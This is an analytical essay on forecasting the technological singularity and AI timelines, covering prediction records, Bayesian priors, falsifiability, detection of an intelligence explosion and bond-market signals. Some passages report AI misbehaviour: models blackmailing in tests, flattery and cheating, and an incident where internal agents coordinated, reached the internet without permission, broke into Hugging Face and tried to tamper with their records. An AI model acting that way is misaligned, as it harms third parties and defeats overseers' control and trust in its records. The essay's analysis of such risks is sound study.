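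Hardware offers a better test, because Vinge had said hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s if he was wrong. Processors did stop getting much faster at about that time, at a few billion clock cycles a second, but the cause was heat rather than the difficulty of automating chip design, as he had supposed. Manufacturers put more processors side by side instead, and total computing power kept growing. In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) thought hardware was still on the path Hans Moravec had projected. Parallel chips also turned out to be well suited to neural networks, as Good had expected.

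The sign Vinge trusted most has also appeared, as developers have moved from specifying every step of a program to training neural networks. In his 2003 notes, Vinge said the strongest argument against a singularity was that people might fail to organise powerful hardware. Of all the signs, the move to training is the best evidence for his view, because in 2003 it could easily have failed to happen. It removes an obstacle to a singularity but doesn't show when one would occur.

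### Always about twenty years away

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who both worked on the risks of advanced AI, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. If they had had real evidence about the date, later forecasters should have predicted shorter waits. A prediction about twenty years out is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age, and found little support for it.

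Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced the mistake in 2016, and they agreed with her. Their general reason for distrusting the experts is still good. People become good judges when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do every day, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets no feedback until it is too late to learn from it.

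None of this shows that AI was far away. Someone who predicted in 2012 that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years would have said 2027 to 2037, which may well turn out to be right. The study is a reason to give little weight to a date on its own and to look for forecasts that can be checked within a year or two.

### Too slow for eighteen months

Todd scored forecasts of that kind in October 2026. He looked at forecasts of the previous eighteen months by AI experts, company leaders, members of the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. He also included his own. Almost everyone had expected too little:

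| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was above most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was well above most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
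| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. Experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that a reader who took a company leader's "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

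He gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the change didn't last, but it did. He also misread benchmarks. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, so on a steady trend a score of 10% would rise to 20% in the same time, not 12%.

*AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two people who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had described (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They later raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario was still among the most accurate forecasts that Todd examined, and it underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Its largest AI company earns $38 billion a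 year by September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Todd's results are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI in this period, but the table contains less evidence than its length suggests, because its rows aren't fully independent. If AI improves faster than people expect, it beats forecasts on mathematics, programming and revenue at the same time. Most of the questions are also about things that are easy to measure, such as benchmark scores and revenue. The same forecasters were right that the economy would carry on much as before. We can't tell from their errors on benchmarks whether their dates for superintelligence are also too late, because that depends on how well AI learns to do work that is hard to grade.

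### The dates people gave in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the group's forecasters think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that a TED-AI will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

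The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel that answered questions between 20 April and 11 May. Under the panel's definition, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. Unusually, AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it exists.

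| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | More likely than not in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, a median of 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, a median of 2047 |

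The years 2050 and 2047 look earlier than they should because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40%. Their 25% chance by 2039 and 75% chance by 2065, which also assume that AGI comes this century, become 20% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation treats the median answers as if one person had given them all, which is only roughly right.

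### Why the dates are decades apart

People who talk about "timelines" often mean different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists some of them, including the date when a system first has some ability, the date when it changes the physical world and the date after which people can no longer alter the course of events. The AI Futures Project and the panel differ in this way, because a system could meet the project's definition inside a laboratory, while the panel's AGI has to be for sale at a reasonable price.

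The rule about panel agreement makes the forecast dates even later. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045. Answers to such questions are also easy to misreport. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discussed an error in how the institute had presented an earlier question of this kind. titotal explained the error in detail, and the institute corrected its report.

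But definitions can't explain most of the gap. TED-AI requires more ability than AGI, since it must beat the top experts at almost everything, while AGI only has to beat a very good professional at nine tasks in ten. Yet TED-AI has the earlier forecast date. Prices and arguments among panellists might add a few years, but not thirty.

Timing explains some of the rest. The panel answered in the spring, before AI solved its first Millennium problem and before the report that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast. The median expert on the panel expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same panel might well give earlier dates now.

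The deepest disagreement is about the feedback loop. Lifland and colleagues relied most on METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate for AI, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. They infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They expect a SAR to speed up progress much further, and a TED-AI to follow soon afterwards. Someone who doubts the feedback loop can accept every measurement and still expect the last few occupations to take decades.

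The evidence for the early dates is recent and mostly comes from one company. METR said it would not be surprised if the speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 instead of 2. Taking 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale turns 2 into the figure of 1.7, but it turns 1.3 into only 1.2 and 3 into 2.4. The group also extrapolated several other measures, such as how much faster employees say AI makes them and how much of Anthropic's research is automated, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is reassuring, but it would be more so if the data came from different companies or longer periods. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%, and he thinks some people are overreacting.

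### Laplace's rule

Is there a sensible starting point for someone who distrusts both the panel and the extrapolations? The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for events about which we know only how often they have happened so far. Suppose success has the same unknown chance p every year, and that before the first year we consider all values of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n years of failure, low values of p fit the record better, so each value gets a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of success next year is the weighted average of p:

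∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. AI research became a field of its own at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years have passed without success, so the chance for the next year is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. Over the next m years, the same reasoning gives m/(n + m + 1), which is 10/81 or about 12% for ten years.

The answer depends heavily on when we start counting:

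| Start | Years of failure | Chance next year | Chance in ten years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1837, Charles Babbage designs a general-purpose computer | 189 | 0.5% | 5% | 2216 |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 1.4% | 12% | 2097 |
| 2012, a neural network wins the main contest in image recognition | 14 | 6.3% | 40% | 2041 |

There is a case for each of these dates. But anyone who picks 2012 does so because AI has done so well since then, which means using the recent trend to choose the starting point of a rule that isn't supposed to depend on it.

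The rule also gives absurd results for the early years. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the first-year chance to 92%. By 2026 the choice of months or years hardly matters, because 70 years of failures outweigh the starting assumption.

A bigger fault is that the rule gives every year of failure the same weight. It counts 1974, when computers could barely play chess, the same as 2026, when they solved famous open problems in mathematics. If 2027 also passes without success, the estimate will fall from 1 in 72 to 1 in 73, however much AI has improved.

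A Bayesian can fix this by using the rule as a prior and updating on what we know about the trend. A chance of 1 in 72 is odds of 1 to 71. If what we see inside AI companies is 40 times as likely when superintelligence is a year away as when it is further off, the odds become 40 to 71, or 36%. That is close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for a TED-AI before 2028. To reach the top of the range, 65%, what we see would have to be about 130 times as likely.

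The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the signs are independent. Three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, have a combined ratio of 125. If all three reflect the same burst of progress at the same company, together they may be little stronger than one sign, and a single ratio of 5 raises the chance only to about 7%.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to fix the prior. He called his priors semi-informative because they use some knowledge, such as when research began and how often ambitious research succeeds, but not anyone's view of how close AI is. He was forecasting the arrival of a computer program that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

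Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% chance in the first year with a more believable figure, f. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

1/(1/f + n)

If f is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule again. Davidson chose f using comparisons such as how often scientists have achieved goals that a serious field was working towards, how often technology has transformed society, and how quickly mathematicians have settled famous conjectures. He preferred values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. With that estimate, the chance for the next year after seventy failed years is 1 in 370, or about 0.3%.

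This is far more sensible than Laplace's rule for 1956, but it makes the historical record nearly irrelevant. Seventy years of failure moved the estimate only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Starting from the two ends of Davidson's range would give 1 in 1,070 or 1 in 170, more than a sixfold difference. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on which past achievements look most like AI. The conjectures show how awkward that choice can be, because AI has now settled so many open problems that the old rate no longer applies.

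He also questioned whether a trial should be a year. Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, and they have vastly more computing power, so success is more likely in a recent year than in an early one. Suppose the field does as much research in the next ten years as it did in the past seventy. If a trial is a year, there are ten more trials, and the chance of success is 10/379, or 2.6%. If a trial is an average past year's worth of research, there are seventy more, and the chance is 70/439, or 16%. Davidson combined several versions of the calculation and estimated a chance of about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

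That result was always a starting point for people to adjust as they learned more. Davidson has since built a toy model of what happens if AI can improve its own software without more chips. According to Lifland and colleagues, the model leads to superintelligence in about a year if such self-improvement is possible. The two results don't contradict each other, because the earlier one leaves out nearly everything the toy model assumes.

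### Revisions that people can see coming

Forecasters keep changing their dates, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed what this implies in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He noticed that danger from AI feels more real to people once they see impressive systems, even ones they had expected. He argued that if you can foresee that next year's systems will make you more worried, you should be more worried now.

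The argument follows from the rules of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that superintelligence arrives by 2030, and let E be a piece of evidence we might soon see. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

so today's probability has to be the average of the probabilities we might hold tomorrow. Suppose a forecaster says 20% today. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that the next report from an AI company will be impressive, in which case she would say 50%, and that otherwise she would say 5%. The average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5%, or 32%. She should say 32% today, or admit that she doesn't expect the report to move her so much. For the same reason, someone who says 10% today can give at most a 20% chance to ever saying 50%.

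The rule allows big changes, as long as nobody can predict their direction on average, which is hard to judge from the outside. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows several forecasters who have published more than one date. Members of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, so anyone who extrapolated from their revisions at the end of 2025 would have predicted the wrong direction. By the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers had shifted from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the forecasts hardly changed in August. The largest shift came less than three months later.

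In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. If that estimate was reasonable, the METR report was a real surprise and a large revision was the right response. Mowshowitz thinks the estimate wasn't reasonable, and that people should have made a large part of that revision months earlier, because the companies had already been publishing similar claims about their own pace. He is probably right that many people waited for METR to confirm what they half believed. Those who had doubted the companies' figures had a better reason to wait, because METR's outside estimate gave them new evidence.

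Carlsmith's rule is easiest to apply when errors keep going in the same direction. A forecaster whose predictions have been too slow on most questions for a year, and who expects the next one to be too slow as well, should adjust it until an error in either direction seems equally likely. Todd says he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

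## What evidence would count against a singularity?

Forecasters who miss a date for superintelligence usually name a later one. Sometimes they have learned something in between. But believers in a prophecy also name a new date when the world fails to end, and some critics think the singularity is likewise an idea that no event could show to be false.

### Prophecy or forecast?

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record so far counts against a singularity. Sixty years after Good's paper, there had been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. Attempts at self-improving AI had levelled off after a cycle or two, and humans had devised every major new design since 2023. Performance had risen smoothly with computing power, with no upward bend in the curve. Annual research spending had grown from $52 billion to about $250 billion since 2020, while the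 annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, instead criticize the theory itself. Their paper, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They think a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives should make predictions about the systems we already have, and is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes none. They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they call the book's method closer to theology than to science. Yudkowsky and Soares discount the friendliness of today's chatbots because developers train them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could just as well suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office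 of planning to poison everyone.

Others object to the certainty. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces one argument from Vinge to *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. The argument is that because computer hardware improves exponentially, technology as a whole will too, indefinitely, and so runaway growth must follow. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts the probabilities people now give for an AI catastrophe with a calculation made in 1662 by John Graunt, a London merchant. Graunt used parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six, and anyone with the same records could check his result.

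Together these complaints are serious. Supporters consider the event inevitable but give no date for it, and nobody else can check the probability they assign to it. But the complaints are not fully consistent. If sixty years of evidence refute the idea, as El Louadi thinks, then it was testable. El Louadi actually concludes by calling for "a Bayesian update toward skepticism", and the size of that update depends on what the hypothesis led us to expect.

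Good's claim was about what would happen once a machine surpassed every human designer. Sixty years without such a machine count against people who expected one early, including Good, but don't show what the machine would do. Most of the other findings would look the same whether or not an explosion is coming. Economists who take an explosion seriously also assume that ideas get harder to find, so they expect research costs to rise for as long as people do the research. MMLU scores can't go above 100%, so the gains had to shrink. The finding that people had invented all the major designs is better evidence against an explosion, but it dates from 2025, before AI was doing a quarter of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision.

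If no evidence counts against a singularity until machines do all the research, a believer can always say that the real test hasn't begun. That is reasonable only if the believer explains in advance how we would recognise when the test has begun, what should happen next, and within how many years.

### Popper's test and the Bayesian one

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" passes this test because one black swan would refute it. "A singularity will happen one day" fails because no wait is long enough to contradict it, while "there will never be a singularity" passes because a singularity would refute it. A claim can fail the test and still be true, as "there is a black swan somewhere" does. The test is also hard to apply to probabilities, since a forecast of 70% is strictly compatible with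 either outcome.

For a Bayesian, evidence counts against a hypothesis if it is less probable under that hypothesis than under a rival, even if it doesn't contradict the hypothesis. We therefore always have to name the rival. Yudkowsky's view differed clearly from the view that human-level AI was centuries away, and evidence from the last few years has helped to decide between them. It is much harder to find a prediction that distinguishes his view from the view that the same powerful agents will arrive but treat us well.

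Some of Yudkowsky's defenders conclude that if pessimists and optimists expect the same observations until superintelligence arrives, nothing we see before then supports the optimists over the pessimists either. That is right if both make definite predictions. But a theory that allows any outcome has to spread its probability over all of them, so it becomes less likely relative to a theory with a more specific prediction whenever that prediction comes true.

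Yudkowsky and Soares treat blackmail by a model in a test as evidence of "alien drives", but they give little weight to friendly behaviour by chatbots. Barnett and colleagues think this is unfair. Giving the two unequal weight can be justified, however. Suppose testers have a 30% chance of catching a model at blackmail if the alien-drives theory is true, and a 10% chance if its rival is true. Catching one triples the odds in favour of the theory, while catching none multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The absence of blackmail is therefore weaker evidence than its presence, but it still counts against the theory, and anyone who counts the blackmail has to count the years without it too. Barnett and colleagues also dispute the 30% and the 10%. They say that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all typically human, so a theory of "human drives" explains them better.

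### When the event doesn't arrive

Suppose you give a 50% prior to a version of the singularity hypothesis that puts a 70% chance on superintelligence arriving by the end of 2030. The rival is that it never arrives. If 2030 ends without it, the first hypothesis gave that outcome a 30% chance and the rival gave it 100%:

P(hypothesis | nothing by 2030) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 23%

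A version with no date gives superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving by 2030. If it doesn't arrive by then, the same calculation lowers the probability of this version from 50% to only 49%, because the forecast is so vague. For the same reason, the forecast would deserve little credit if superintelligence did arrive by 2030.

This also shows what is wrong with simply moving the date. Suppose you begin by thinking all three hypotheses are equally likely:

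| Hypothesis | Chance of arrival by 2030 | Before | After nothing by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early singularity | 70% | 33% | 13% |
| Late singularity | 5% | 33% | 42% |
| No singularity | 0% | 33% | 44% |

The early version loses 20 percentage points of probability. More than half of those points should go to "no singularity", so a believer who moves them all to the late version has made a mistake. Belief in a singularity of either kind falls from 67% to 56%. Naming a later date after a missed prediction is therefore reasonable only if you also become less sure that a singularity will happen.

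Many small misses can change a forecast substantially, even though a single one may not. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen in the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. That confidence hardly changes after one day without the event, is still 98% after 500 days, and falls to about 50% only after 990. By then, the chance of the event happening the next day has risen from 0.1% to about 5%, so it can be sensible to become more doubtful that something will ever happen and also more alert to it happening tomorrow.

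Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is also nearly over. If he gave an 80% chance to an arrival in that window, spread evenly over the 25 years, only four of those years remain after the end of 2026. If the only evidence by then were that the singularity hadn't arrived, the chance of an arrival inside the window would be down to about 39%. But what AI has done since 2023 is strong evidence in the other direction.

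### How soon could anyone tell?

El Louadi sees no upward bend in the curves, but a bend is not easy to see, so its apparent absence is weaker evidence against a singularity. Li and colleagues worked out how long an observer would need to tell an intelligence explosion from steady exponential growth.

In their model, improvements to AI software arrive at random. Suppose each one makes the software 10% better and the feedback exponent ε is 0.39, the central estimate for AI research. Each improvement then makes the next one arrive about 3.8% faster on average, because 1.1^0.39 ≈ 1.038. If growth is steady, the average wait stays at about 19 days, given their starting speed. The speedup is hard to see because individual waits vary so much. Even when the average is 19 days, about one wait in seven lasts more than 38.

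The observer has to decide between the two after a fixed number of improvements, n, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever is true. For small improvements, Li and colleagues prove that the number needed is about

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is 1.645, the normal-distribution value for a 5% error, and ℓ = ε × ln(1.1) ≈ 0.0372 is the amount each improvement adds to the logarithm of the rate. The first factor is 3.19 and the second is 8.98, so n is about 29.

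The odd power arises because the evidence grows faster than the number of observations. After n improvements, the logarithm of the rate has shifted by nℓ, and the information in each wait depends on the square of the shift so far. These squares add up to a total proportional to n³ℓ², and the observer can decide once this total is large enough.

The formula is exact only in the limit of tiny improvements. The exact answer here is 30, which takes 11.4 months on average. The explosion takes 17.0 months on average, so about five and a half are left. By then the software is already 17 times as good as at the start. The warning depends heavily on the size of the steps:

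| Each improvement makes the software | Improvements needed | Average time to a decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress comes in a few big jumps, the observer gets a week or two of warning after two years of watching.

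Li and colleagues deliberately made the observer's job easy. The observer knows the original speed of progress and how strong the acceleration would be, and sees every improvement on the day it arrives. Someone who didn't know the original speed would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. With 10% steps, that would leave roughly three months. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations would be enough. The 5% error rate also applies only to a single decision, so someone who repeated the test every month would raise more false alarms. Outsiders are worse off because they see model releases and papers instead of the improvements.

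Anyone who plans to act only on proof will probably act late. In the model with doublings, a response that takes a year to prepare has at least a 95% chance of being ready in time only if preparation begins while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even someone who began on the first day would have only an 86% chance of finishing in time.

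If we knew that ε was 0.39, five years without an explosion after machines took over all the research would practically rule out the model. With doubling-sized steps, the chance of such a long wait would be far below 0.1%. But ε may be barely above zero, and Li and colleagues show that this possibility makes the average wait infinite even if an explosion is certain.

On their illustrative distribution, five years without an explosion after full automation would lower its probability from 74% to about 30%, and ten would lower it to about 18%. That is still substantial evidence, though much weaker than if ε were known, and each extra year adds less than the one before. Believers in an explosion could also still say that it is merely slow, so they should commit to a date here too. An explosion that takes ten years to start is hardly the event that Good described, and a prediction that it would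 start within five years of full automation would be false if those years passed without one.

### What would change people's minds

In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2023. The Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery, to find "cruxes". These were questions with an answer by 2030 that would change the participants' beliefs about 2100 as much as possible. The eleven sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were experts whom staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended.

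The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun giving AI risk, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding didn't cause the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of prominent guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, also traces most of the disagreement to different views about causes and forecasts rather than moral values.

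One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without help. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned participants would relax somewhat if years of AI progress produced no such finding. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

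No question could have done much better than this. If both sides had agreed that one observation would settle the matter, and roughly agreed on how likely it was, they would have had similar beliefs to begin with. An average also hides large changes in belief in unlikely cases. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and whose crux has a 20% chance of coming true. The sceptic would go up to 3.4% if it did and down to 0.4% if it didn't, an eightfold difference.

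The two sides agreed more about the singularity itself than their forecasts of catastrophe suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the dispute was about speed, the part of Vinge's argument with the least support. Resolving questions about near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, would do little to narrow the disagreement.

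Something like the demonstration the sceptics asked for may already have happened. Chan and colleagues describe an incident with about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to work separately on hacking tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the agents were assigned to hack and didn't set themselves up outside OpenAI's systems. But sceptics who said in 2023 that they would be swayed only by real incidents should accept this one as evidence.

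### Asking the bond market

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed in a January 2023 forum post that long-term interest rates show whether investors expect transformative AI. They developed the idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects to be dead. Lenders would then have to offer higher interest to attract savings. In the standard formula, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

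ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ the yearly chance of extinction, g the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which is the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, makes it 31%. Ordinary growth with a 10% yearly chance of extinction makes it 13%. Good and bad outcomes push the rate the same way, which is why they prefer it to share prices. AI could make companies more valuable or wipe out their owners, so an expected singularity might move shares in either direction.

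They supported the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. Real interest rates at 30- to 50-year maturities were low when they wrote the post, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong.

The first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because long-term interest rates hardly respond to a small chance of a huge change. Suppose investors expect 20 ordinary years followed by 10 years of 30% growth. If they are certain of this, the formula gives a 30-year rate of about 12%. If they give it a 50% chance and otherwise expect 30 ordinary years, the rate is only about 5.1%. At a 10% chance, it is 3.3%, barely above the 3% they would accept without AI. A bond's payout is worth more to investors in the ordinary future, where they have less money,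 so that future has the most influence on the bond's price. Low rates can therefore be evidence that investors are not confident of an early singularity, but they are little evidence that investors dismiss the possibility.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth meant new products such as a treatment for ageing, people might save more to afford them. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, also by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, points out that no bank pays an analyst to work out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%, so nobody corrects the interest rate if it is wrong.

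Bond yields have since moved the other way. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then grouped the releases by whether the forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had moved earlier or later. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases where it moved earlier. Around the other 13, the changes in yields were smaller and could easily have been chance.

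Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates and controlled for other economic news, and the pattern mostly held up. But 30 dates is a small sample for a market that reacts to many other things, and the result was no longer statistically significant when they left out certain pairs of releases.

In the simple theory, falling yields mean that investors expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If the effects had lasted and added up over 30 releases, expected annual growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, or the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 3 points. Both changes are hard to believe, because investors had just heard that AI was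 improving faster than expected.

Economists have other explanations for lower yields. The gains from AI may go to rich people who save a lot, or faster growth may make the government's debt safer, and either would lower yields even if investors expected a boom. If an approaching singularity could push interest rates up or down, a move in either direction has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so interest rates are a poor test. The study is still some evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, which many people would have doubted in 2022.

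### What to watch for

The list below therefore excludes interest rates. It also excludes Nordhaus's economic measures, which would probably change too late. The first two dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies did, missing either date would be evidence about politics rather than the feedback loop.

| Date | Observation | Which way it should move belief |
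|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | An AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, as the AI Futures Project expects | If so, strongly towards an early singularity. If not, away from that group's dates, but hardly against a later one. |
| Mid-2028 | AI completes research projects that take people months, which Chan and colleagues get from a tentative extension of recent trends | If so, towards full automation within a few years. If not, towards the view that the last tasks will take much longer. |
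| End of 2030 | Smarter-than-human AI exists | If not, Vinge's window has closed, and a 50% belief in a version that gave 70% by this date falls to 23%. |
| End of 2030 | METR or a similar group finds that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown without help | If so, sceptics should worry more about a catastrophe. If not, the concerned should worry less. |
| 18 months after AI does all AI research | Progress is about ten times as fast as at the start | If so, strongly towards an intelligence explosion. If it is slowing down instead, strongly against one. |
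| Five years after AI does all AI research | There has still been no explosion | Against one, from 74% to about 30% on the distribution that Li and colleagues use. |
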